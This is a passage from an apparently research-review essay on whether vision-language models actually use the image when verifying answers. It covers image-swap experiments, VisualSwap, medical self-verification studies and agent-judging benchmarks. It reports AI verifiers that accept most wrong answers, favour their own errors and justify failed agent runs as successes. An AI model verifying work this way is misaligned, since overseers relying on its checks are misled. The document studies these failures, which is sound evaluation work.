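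A fair comparison of what the model writes as generator and as verifier would use the same images and questions and ask for the same amount of visual detail. Otherwise, a generator that must describe the scene will mention more of it than a verifier that must be brief, regardless of how much each uses the image. It would also help to add a third condition in which the model has to justify a given candidate answer, as in He and colleagues' experiment. If the model describes less when judging a candidate than when justifying it, the presence of the candidate can't be the reason.

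Length needs to be equal too, or the researchers should report claims per 100 words and the share of claims that are true. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) shows how much length can matter. Models wrote critiques of images, and a program measured how similar these were to human critiques. Giving a model the right image rather than a random one raised similarity by only about 0.02 on average. Under one prompt, long critiques scored below unrelated text whichever image the model received, while length-limited critiques scored slightly above it.

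Claims that repeat the candidate should be counted separately, because a verifier can copy them without the image. As an invented example, suppose that in the photograph of four people and a coat on a chair, one person wears a red scarf and a lamp hangs over the table. The generator writes, "In this photograph, there are five people around a table. One wears a red scarf and a lamp hangs overhead." The candidate passed to the verifier is "five people around a table", and the verifier writes, "There are five people around the table, so it's correct."

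| | Generator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20 | 10 |
| Visual claims | 4 | 2 |
| Visual claims per 100 words | 20 | 20 |
| True claims | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Claims not copied from the candidate | 4 | 0 |

The same two texts can give three different results, depending on how a study counts references to the image. The verifier makes half as many references as the generator in total, but the same number per 100 words. If copied claims are excluded, the verifier adds no references of its own.

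Researchers shouldn't discard a claim just because the verifier copied it from the candidate answer. If the candidate answer is "four people" and that is correct, a verifier that counted carefully would also say "four people". Researchers should therefore include both right and wrong candidates in the comparison and record how often the verifier repeats a false detail.

It should also separately score the claim that decides the question. The claims about the scarf and the lamp raise the generator's share of true claims but have no bearing on the number of people. A verifier that wrote "Only four people, and a coat on the chair" would make two claims, like the verifier in the example, but would catch the error.

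An automatic scorer may not be good enough for that deciding claim. A vision-language model that checks "there are five people" is itself a verifier, and it could also count the coat as a fifth person. For counts, people should label the images by hand.

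## What happens when the image is removed or swapped during the check

An attention map shows where a network placed its weights while it computed a verdict, but not what the verdict would have been for a different picture. To find that out, researchers keep the question, the candidate and the instructions the same, change only the image, and run the check again. For a question q, a candidate c and two images A and B, the effect of the change is

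P(accept | A, q, c) − P(accept | B, q, c).

If this difference is larger than chance would produce, the image must have influenced the verdict, because nothing else changed. Researchers don't need to know which layers carried the information, and unequal prompt lengths are no longer a problem because both runs contain the same text.

A difference of zero is harder to interpret. The verifier may have ignored the image, images A and B may both show the detail that decides the answer, or the text may already contain that detail.

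### Choosing an answer without the image

Wu and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Each model wrote four or eight answers to each question and then chose the best (best-of-N selection), either with the image or without it. The questions were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA170K and 1,000 problems from MathVista, which covers more kinds of mathematics and includes real-world pictures.

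Wu and colleagues write that the verifier sometimes performs better without the image. Elsewhere they make the claim without "sometimes", which fits their numbers less well. The table gives accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it, in percentage points, so a positive number means the image helped.

| Model | GeoQA, 4 answers | GeoQA, 8 answers | MathVista, 4 answers | MathVista, 8 answers |
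|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | +0.7 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| R1-VL-7B | +0.6 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | −4.1 | −4.5 | −1.8 | +3.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | −1.9 | −0.6 | +7.3 | +4.3 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.5 |

The image made no consistent difference. Selection was more accurate without it in ten comparisons, more accurate with it in nine, and tied in one. The average difference was 0.1 points. Many of the differences are too small to mean much. VL-Rethinker-7B's 0.1-point difference on GeoQA amounts to about one question. If removing the image changed whether the choice was right on 10% of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 points. Eight of the differences are larger than that, four favoring selection with the image and four favoring selection without it.

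The image could have had an effect even though the average is near zero. When choosing among four answers, VLAA-Thinker-7B got 73 more MathVista questions right with the image than without it, while R1-VL-7B got 45 fewer right. The image may also have corrected some choices and made about as many others wrong. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the choice changed, which would measure the image's effect directly.

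Majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, beat selection with the image in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and its average lead over all 20 was 7.6 points. The verifier had all the answers in its prompt, so it could have matched this result by counting them.

The prompt probably made the image harder to use. It required a reply that began "I choose response [number] because", so the model had to name its choice before writing anything about the figure. It also described the candidates as texts and didn't mention an image. A verifier that worked through the figure before choosing might have gained more from it.

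Even without the image, the verifier could learn about the figure from candidate answers that included reasoning such as "angle 1 is 60°", and could check the arithmetic from there. Wu and colleagues also say that the two VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing an answer. The smaller one got 44.2% of the GeoQA questions right with a single answer, but only 27.5% when asked to choose among four with the image. Its scores therefore also depend on how well it followed the instruction.

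### Judging with a black or unrelated image

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, extended this kind of test to closed models. They had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, first with the right image and then with a black or an unrelated one. They wrote the questions so that a judge would need the image. If y is the score with the right image and ŷ the score after the change, their measure is the average of

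max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

over all cases where y is above 1. A value of 0 means that the score never fell, and 1 means that it always fell to the minimum. A fall from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.28 |
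| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 |

These closed models, both from late 2025, behaved very differently. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the lowest score when the image was black, while GPT-5.1 mostly kept its original score. GPT-5.1's scores hardly fell even when both the image and the question were missing (0.20). A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it relies on the image when judging.

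The measure excludes score increases, so random variation alone would push it above zero, and the lowest values in the table may overstate the image's influence. Three smaller models wrote the answers, so most judges were scoring another model's work. Still, the large values for Gemini and Claude show that at least some vision-language models use the image when they judge answers.

On average, an unrelated image lowered scores more than a black one. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges are better at detecting a contradiction than at noticing that evidence is missing. An experiment that only removes the image may therefore underestimate how much a verifier can use the image.

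### Swapping in a similar image

A black or unrelated image tests only whether the verifier responds to large changes. Jin and colleagues tested a smaller change in the revised *Verification Mirage*. They replaced each medical image with the most similar other image in the same dataset for the same type of question. They measured similarity with BiomedCLIP, a network that turns medical images into vectors so that similar images get similar vectors. Then they reran the check on candidates that a verifier had accepted with the original image.

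Averaged over six models and five datasets, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the true acceptances persisted after the image was swapped. An acceptance can persist even if the verifier looks at the image, because the candidate may fit the new image too. If the question is whether a scan is a CT or an MRI, the most similar scan is probably of the same kind, and a verifier that examines it closely should still accept "CT". A wrong candidate can even become right, since "fracture" may be false for the original X-ray and true for its replacement. Jin and colleagues had no reference answers for the new pairings, so they couldn't say how many acceptances should have persisted, and the rates don't measure how often the verifiers ignored the image.

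True and false acceptances survived the image swap at similar rates, with false ones slightly less likely to survive. False acceptances therefore seem to depend on the image about as much as true ones do, but on content that doesn't settle the question, or on a misreading of the content that does. If true acceptances came from reading the image and false ones from judging how plausible the candidate sounded, a new image would have undone many of the true acceptances and almost none of the false ones. The comparison is imperfect because correct candidates may fit the replacement images more often than wrong ones.

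Pooling the individual verdicts gives higher rates, probably because the averages above give each combination of model and dataset the same weight.

| | Accepted with the original image | Still accepted with the new image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidates | 1,055 | 784 | 74.3% |
| Correct candidates | 1,218 | 970 | 79.6% |

The 5.3-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 9.9, so the swap separates the groups slightly. But it would hardly help anyone find the errors. Before the swap, 46% of the accepted candidates were wrong, compared with 45% of those that survived it and 52% of those that didn't.

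On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the verifiers reversed most of their acceptances. They still accepted only 35.3% of the wrong answers and 38.3% of the correct answers they had accepted before, so the image clearly mattered, but the two rates were close. Some of the reversals may be random. The experiment started only from accepted answers, so any variation between runs would count as a reversal, and Jin and colleagues don't report rerunning the check with the original image for comparison.

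Even when an image changes a model's verdict, the verdict isn't necessarily grounded in the image. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested judges that had to assess a text and disregard the accompanying image. Irrelevant images still made their verdicts less stable, without giving the judges any useful information.

### Changing only the object in question

A better test is to edit only the object that decides the answer, so that the right response is known in advance. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, though their models were answering questions rather than checking answers. They asked the models whether a photograph contained a certain object, such as a baseball glove, and it always did. This task is close to verification because the model has to confirm or reject something proposed in the question.

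Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to 99% of these questions with the original photographs. When the researchers blacked out the object's exact pixels, it still answered "yes" 94% of the time, perhaps partly because the black shape kept the object's outline. Blacking out a whole box around the object lowered the figure to 84%. When an image editor replaced the object with a different one, the model still answered "yes" 34% of the time, although the correct answer was always "no". Across six open-weight models, the rate of wrong "yes" answers after this replacement ranged from 27% to 63%. With no image at all, accuracy fell to near chance, so the models did use the photographs. They seem to have relied partly on the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field that makes a glove likely.

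Weak sensitivity to the image detail that decides the answer is therefore not unique to verifiers. To test fairly whether verifying makes it worse, an experimenter would show the same model the same edited images both when it answers and when it verifies. Rendered scenes would make this easier for spatial questions, since the experimenter can move one box and know how the verdict should change.

Lan and colleagues also measured log p(yes) − log p(no), or how strongly the model preferred "yes". It fell after every edit to the object, often without changing the answer. Recording only "correct" or "incorrect" would miss such an effect, so experiments on verifiers should also record the probability of each verdict.

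### Keeping the image and changing the text

The reverse experiment measures how much text alone can change a model's verdict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a candidate answer, with or without an explanation supporting that answer. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to describe incorrectly. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the candidate answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct.

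| | Wrong candidates rejected | Correct candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that led to the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |

An explanation made the judges more willing to accept everything. Cai and colleagues separated this from a loss of discrimination with two standard quantities. If z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and R₋ and R₊ are the rejection rates for wrong and correct candidates, then

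d′ = z(R₋) − z(R₊) and c = ½ [z(R₋) + z(R₊)].

The measure d′ shows how well the judge separates wrong candidates from correct ones, and c is the judge's threshold, which is lower when it accepts candidates more readily. The threshold fell by 0.39 with a short justification and by 0.45 with the full reasoning, while d′ showed no clear change on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so anyone who measured only accuracy would miss the drop in threshold.

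The content of the explanation affected the judges' decisions. Generic text with no details about the question made them slightly stricter. Reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter, raising the share of correct candidates they rejected by 30.7 percentage points. So the shift towards acceptance came from text that supported the candidate, not from extra length.

The effect was larger in the eight open-weight models, at about 20 points for wrong candidates. In two of the six closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejection of wrong candidates rose instead. Jin and colleagues used a two-call self-check, which avoids this influence because the verifier receives only the candidate. An in-line self-check is exposed to it because everything the model has written to support its answer is still in the context.

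### Do answers with a self-check do better?

A model sometimes goes back on an earlier step or checks a result in its written reasoning. Developers call these points in the reasoning "aha moments" and often treat them as a sign that training has taught the model to correct itself. Wu and colleagues used a GPT-4o model to find them in the answers of the same five models. They conclude that aha moments don't improve accuracy, or, as they put it in the conference version's abstract, that they bring no consistent gains.

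Answers with an aha moment were right between 28.1% and 65.5% of the time, depending on the model. For questions where the selected answer was wrong, Wu and colleagues also searched the unselected answers for a correct one that contained an aha moment. They found one for 2.7% to 19.5% of these questions.

This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Wu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of answers without aha moments, and they don't say which dataset the figures come from. If it was GeoQA, then for three of the models, answers with aha moments were more accurate than the best selection method with four answers, and for two they were less accurate. Aha moments may also be more common on hard questions, which would make the answers containing them less accurate even if the checks helped. And a check of the algebra counts as an aha moment even if it doesn't involve the image. The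 result gives no reason to trust an answer more when it contains a self-check, and it doesn't show whether the check used the image.

### Removing the image partway through the reasoning

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how long a model needs the image. They had QVQ-72B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, start solving MathVista problems. They then cut off its reasoning at one of eight points, deleted the image and had the model finish from the text alone. They left out the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without ever receiving the image.

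Deleting the image halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while deleting it early lowered it by about 20 points. By the midpoint, the model's text apparently contained most of the information it needed from the image.

Relying on that text is harmless as long as it is accurate. A model that has correctly written "the angle is 60°" doesn't need to read the angle again. But if the text is wrong, the model has to look at the image again to find the error. Removing the image can't show whether the model would do this, because it leaves the model nothing to check the text against.

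### Swapping the image just before the model checks it

Shi and colleagues deliberately made the picture conflict with the model's earlier reasoning, using a method they call VisualSwap. A model first reasons about one picture and reaches an answer. The researchers then add a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check the figure again" to its reasoning, replace the picture with a similar one that has a different answer, and let the model continue.

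VS-Bench, built for this purpose, contains 800 pairs of pictures, with 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge. For each pair, annotators took the picture from an existing question and used an AI image editor to change the detail that decides the answer. In one pair, an angle of 60° becomes 50°, and a model that had reasoned from 60° kept using 60° after the swap. In another, the question involves subtracting the purple objects in a scene, and the second picture has a cyan cube in place of a purple one. The model still counted the purple cube. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the deciding difference every time, although they could compare the two pictures directly.

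The model cannot compare the new picture with the first, because the researchers run the whole context through the network again with the new picture in place. All that remains of the first picture is the text about it. The model therefore has a picture and reasoning that misdescribes it, as it would in a real self-check after misreading something in the image.

Accuracy fell sharply for all 15 open-weight models. The largest reported drop was 60 points, for the thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL, from 79.9% on the original pictures to 19.6% on the new pictures with the earlier reasoning. Developers train "thinking" versions to write long reasoning before they answer, while instruction-tuned versions usually reason more briefly. The ERNIE model scored 76.0% on the new pictures without any earlier reasoning, so that reasoning lowered its accuracy by 56 points. The next table compares each model's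 accuracy on the new pictures with and without the earlier reasoning.

| Model family | Drop, instruction-tuned | Drop, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 21.5 | 50.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 28.0 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.1 | 18.9 and 23.8 |

The last row has two thinking models, OpenVLThinker-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B, which other groups trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shi and colleagues say thinking models are nearly three times as vulnerable. That is about right for the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs. In the other families the ratio is two or less, and OpenVLThinker-7B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

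Longer reasoning probably explains part of the difference. When Shi and colleagues kept only the first quarter of the largest Qwen3-VL thinking model's reasoning, the model got 75% of the MathVista questions right after the swap. It got 53.5% right with half of the reasoning and 29.5% with all of it. However, the later parts also contain more conclusions drawn from the old image, and usually the old answer, so length isn't the only thing that changed.

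Errors from the old picture also carried over. The same model had answered 125 questions wrongly before the swap. Afterwards it got 45 of them right, repeated its error on 72, and made a new error on 8.

Two further tests make it less likely that the failure is an artefact. The first swapped the picture where the model had written a phrase like "wait" unprompted, or after a general instruction to reflect, and accuracy was about the same or lower. The second used a completely unrelated picture, and the largest thinking model still pointed out the change or revised its answer accordingly in only 35.6% of cases.

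A model can't find a misreading of the image if it assumes during the check that its earlier reading was right. This applies even in normal use, where the picture never changes and the model may therefore seem to have good reason to trust what it has already written about it.

### When the user asks for the check

The models did much better when the user asked them to look again. In this version, the reasoning about the old picture ends as a complete reply, and a new user message says "Check the image again and re-examine." The new picture and the old reasoning are the same as before.

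| Model | New picture alone | After the model's own phrase | After the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruction-tuned | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest thinking model recovered completely, so it could use the new picture despite the old text. Shi and colleagues tested which part of the user's message caused this. Inserting only the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next raised the model's accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%. Inserting an alarming message about an image mismatch, with a demand for manual inspection, into the model's own reasoning raised it to 47.8%. Only a meaningful request in a new turn raised it to 85.4%.

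The new turn may have led the model to solve the problem again from scratch. Starting over works in VisualSwap because the model can read the new picture correctly, as its score on that picture alone shows. It works much less well on a model's real mistakes. When Jin and colleagues hid the candidate answer and had their verifiers answer again, the verifiers repeated most of those mistakes. A separate verification call is more like the user's request than the model's own phrase, so it should avoid much of the failure seen in VisualSwap, but the model can still misread the image the same way again.

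Shi and colleagues attribute the recovery to attention to the image, which rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own phrase. But attention was also lower before the request than before the phrase. In the four layers they measured in the largest thinking model, attention after the request was only 1% to 29% higher than after the phrase, while accuracy was two and a half times as high. The amount of attention alone seems unlikely to explain that difference in accuracy.

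Changing attention directly gives better evidence that it matters. Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens after the model's own phrase raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter thinking model from 36.6% to 54.8%, still 21 points below its score on the new picture alone. The instruction-tuned version gained 8 points. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports a related effect in ordinary reasoning, without a swap. Inserting the image again helped more than prompting models at intervals to look back, with a final gain of about 1.5% over normal reasoning.

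A model that says it is checking the image again can actually be doing so. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) describes Reflection-V, a model trained to return to the image as it reasons. In one example, attention to the image rises sharply at "Let's check the image again", and the model finds information that its earlier reasoning had missed. Swapping the image at that point would test whether the model can also overrule what it has already written.

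Outside researchers can't run the main VisualSwap test on closed models because the interfaces don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Shi and colleagues could test only the version in which the request comes from the user. Gemini scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% in normal use. However, its task was easier than the open-weight models' because the new picture arrived with the request and Gemini saw a summary of its earlier reasoning instead of the full text.

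## How often the verdicts are right

Jin and colleagues report in the revised *Verification Mirage* that six open-weight models, when checking their own answers to medical questions, accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. They tested each model on five datasets, and false acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

The table averages each model's results over the five datasets. The false rejection rates follow from the other two columns.

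| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 29.7% | 56.9% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 19.8% | 56.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 16.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 6.7% | 53.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 2.8% | 52.7% |
| Average | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |

The models differed much more in how readily they accepted answers than in how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted nearly every answer. Phi-4 rejected more than half of its wrong answers, but also over a third of its correct ones. Balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, ranged from 52.7% to 58.8%. The three medical models (Lingshu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision) did no better than the general-purpose ones, averaging 54.1% against 56.3%.

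Medical images are probably a hard case. On general images, Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower.

In another test, Phi-4 checked a different answer to each of 255 questions on which it had already accepted one answer, with the same image. It accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%). For 68 questions, the two answers were "yes" and "no", so only one could be right, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them. These shares would be lower for answers chosen at random, because the test started from answers that Phi-4 had already accepted. Still, Phi-4 was the strictest of the six verifiers.

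### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a generator is right with probability π, and the verifier accepts a share T of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

In the table above, T averages 81.4% and F averages 71.0%. For π we can use 41.2%, the models' average accuracy before any checking in a sample of 6,000 runs. Out of 1,000 answers, 412 would be right, and the verifier would accept 335 of those. It would also accept 417 of the 588 wrong answers. So an accepted answer would be right in 335 of 752 cases, or about 45% of the time. A rejected answer would be right about 31% of the time.

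Keeping only the accepted answers would therefore raise accuracy by about 3 points and discard a quarter of the answers. This gain in accuracy is the same metric as the gap that Song and colleagues measured in text-only models.

All three inputs are averages, and the 41.2% comes from a different sample than the acceptance rates, so the 45% doesn't describe any particular model. The main results table in Jin and colleagues' paper gives slightly higher average acceptance rates, about 84% for correct answers and 72.9% for wrong ones. They don't explain why the 72.9% differs from the 71.0% in their text, which matches the average of the per-model figures. Either pair gives about 45%.

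A better generator wouldn't make these verdicts more informative. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by T/F, the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that ratio is only 1.15. If the generator were right 90% of the time and the verifier kept the same two rates, accepted answers would be right 91% of the time.

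### Why "57 times higher odds" is weak evidence

The first version of *Verification Mirage* reported that the odds of a verifier error were 57 times as high when the generator was wrong as when it was right. Jin and colleagues concluded that the verifier inherits the generator's blind spots, but a verifier that accepts most answers without examining them would produce a similar number.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A verifier error is a false acceptance if the candidate is wrong and a false rejection if it is right, so the ratio is

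odds(false acceptance) / odds(false rejection).

A verifier that ignored both the image and the answer and accepted 95% of candidates at random would accept 95% of the wrong ones (odds of 19) and reject 5% of the correct ones (odds of 1/19). The ratio of these odds is 19 × 19 = 361, even though this verifier shares no blind spots with the generator. Accepting about 88% of candidates at random would be enough to produce a ratio of 57.

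The coefficients of the regression that produced the 57 imply that, for a typical model, dataset and question type, the verifier accepted 87% of wrong answers and 89% of correct ones, which is very close to the behavior of the verifier described above.

Jin and colleagues also found that the ratio was nearly 400 times as high for one model as for another. Differences in leniency could explain this too, since a verifier that accepts half of everything has a ratio of 1. If leniency were the only difference between models, the models that rejected the fewest correct answers would always have the highest ratios. The regression comes close to this pattern, with a correlation of −0.97 across models, where −1 would be a perfect match.

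In the revised appendix, Jin and colleagues give the ratio as 56.2 and point out that it equals the odds of false acceptance divided by the odds of false rejection. They now rely on a different experiment to support the claim that verifiers are especially lenient towards their own errors.

### Do verifiers favour their own errors?

In the new experiment, all six models answered the questions, and then each judged every wrong answer without knowing which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. A verifier that accepts 95% of all answers would accept its own errors and other models' errors equally often, so leniency alone can't create a difference between the two rates. The analysis also accounts for the possibility that every verifier finds some models' errors more convincing than others'.

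There is good evidence that verifiers accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. All six verifiers did so, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of comparable errors of its own, and 8.53 means about 93%.

Models may prefer their own answers, whether right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge another 1,200 candidate answers, half of them correct. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than those of other models.

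| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors (first experiment) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Models' preference for their own answers averaged 17.6 points when the answers were wrong and 10.5 when they were correct. The 7.1-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 12.0, but much of it comes from Gemma-4, and the difference averages 3.3 points across the other five models. Correct answers also leave less room for a preference, because verifiers accept most of them anyway. Odds ratios are less sensitive to that limit, and when measured that way, the difference isn't statistically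 significant for any single model. Models clearly accept their own errors more readily, but there is only weak evidence that this goes beyond a general preference for their own answers.

That general preference could come from how a model perceives the image, rather than from a liking for a familiar style. If a model reads a shadow on an X-ray as a fracture when it answers, it will probably read the shadow the same way when it checks. It will then accept its own "fracture" and reject another model's "no fracture", whichever is right. This would raise acceptance of a model's own answers in both of the last two columns. Jin and colleagues mention both shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes.

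If a model accepts its own errors too readily, a different verifier should help. In the first version of the paper, Jin and colleagues replaced each self-check with checks by other models. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 12% to 20%, but the overall error rate of the verdicts fell by only 2% to 5%, probably because the other models also rejected more correct answers. Larger verifiers from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers for Qwen, Gemma and MedGemma, but not for Lingshu.

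### Agreement bias when judging other agents

Verifiers also accept too much when the work isn't their own. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested at least 13 families of models as verifiers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on websites and desktop computers. In one task, the agent had to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The verifier received the task and the run's screenshots and actions, then labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. The correct labels came from scripts with direct access to the state of the website or computer.

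Roughly 40% of the about 1,300 runs collected had succeeded. The table's last column combines that 40% with each verifier's two error rates, using the formula above.

| Verifier | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Accepted runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 22% | 14% | 72% |
| GPT-o4, thinking | 29% | 12% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 36% | 8% | 63% |
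| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 47% | 8% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 8% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 49% |

GPT-5's verdicts were far more useful than those of the small medical verifiers. About 40% of attempts succeeded overall in both cases, but the success rate among accepted attempts was 72% for GPT-5 and 45% for the average self-check in Jin and colleagues' study. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different and GPT-5 was judging other models' runs. If GPT-5 is also more lenient towards its own errors, its self-checks would be less useful than these verdicts. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was the newest model in the test, so current models may well do better.

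All 14 model configurations in the main comparison were more likely to accept a failed run than to reject a successful one. This can't be only because models recognise their own work, since most of them judged runs by unrelated models. Agreement bias is therefore a separate problem from own-error dependence, and a self-check can be affected by both.

The verifiers often wrote reasoning that justified a wrong verdict. In one case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and added the first result to the cart without sorting by price or checking out, and the verifier marked this as a success. In another case, the verifier accepted an answer that nothing in the agent's run supported.

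Some of the disagreement comes from the scripts, which can't check how the agent got its result. If the agent picks the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, a script may count the run as a success, while a strict verifier would reject it because the agent never compared prices. After Andrade and colleagues corrected clear errors in the web scripts, the scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on an outside set of runs.

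Common ways of getting better verdicts had mixed results on the web tasks. One verifier originally accepted 56% of failed runs. This fell to 53% when it reasoned step by step before the verdict and to 45% when it used the model's thinking mode. It rose to 64% without the "partial success" option, which suggests that a simple choice between "correct" and "incorrect" may encourage acceptance.

A majority vote over several verdicts barely helped. Voting corrects random errors only if more than half of the verdicts are right. For failed web runs with thinking turned off, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, so many of the votes were wrong too. Asking the model to first write down what a successful run should look like worked better for every model, though it didn't remove the bias.

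### Where self-checks help

Even a weak model can correct its mistakes by checking them. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the older LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. In one description, it mentioned a wall clock that wasn't there. When the researchers asked the same model "Is there a clock in the image?", it answered "No".

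They asked the model such a question about every invented object and deleted the object from the description if the answer was "No". The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of all mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

This is a real gain, but the check still missed most of the errors. About 14 of every 100 objects mentioned were invented. To lower that share to 9.3%, the check had to remove between 5 and 6 of them, or roughly 4 in 10. The model therefore still confirmed about 6 in 10 of its invented objects, not far below the 71% average for medical answers.

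Chen and colleagues also report that LLaVA-1.5-7B does well on POPE, a benchmark of ordinary questions about whether an object is present, with an F1 score of 85.9 out of 100. It did worse on objects it had invented itself, probably because those are the absent objects it finds most plausible in the scene.

The experiment did not measure how often the model wrongly rejects real objects. The researchers used the dataset's labels to identify the invented objects and asked only about those. In practice, the model would have to check every object it mentioned, including the 86 real ones. If it wrongly rejected 10% of the real objects, it would delete 8 or 9 of them while removing 5 or 6 invented ones. The check would remove more invented objects than real ones only if the model wrongly rejected less than about 6% of the real ones.

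Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, studied a check that does include both kinds of error. They had a model choose one of 150 labels for a given region in a crowded scene. The same model then checked whether its label described the object. To make this check easier, they cropped the image to the object, marked the object, or did both. If the verifier rejected the label, the model received that verdict and tried again.

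They compared this with telling the model to "Carefully review and refine your answer", and with perfect feedback, where the model was always told correctly whether its answer was right. The table shows accuracy after three rounds on 100 images from the ADE20k dataset.

| Model | First answer | "Review and refine" | Yes/no self-check | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.9% | 28.5% | 39.3% | 51.6% |
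| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.4% | 50.5% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

The yes/no check helped all four models, but the general instruction to review made them worse. On a second dataset, COCO, the check raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.5 points by the last round, and the instruction to review lowered it for three of the four models. Perfect feedback helped much more, so more accurate verdicts would have improved the models' answers further. On ADE20k, the yes/no check achieved between 3% and 38% of the gain from perfect feedback.

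The instruction to review may have worked poorly partly because "refine" suggests that something needs to change, which would lead a model to give up correct answers. The yes/no verifier also received a cropped or marked image, so the two approaches differ in more than wording. The published version, *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2025), concludes that models can correct such errors with the right prompt and task framing.

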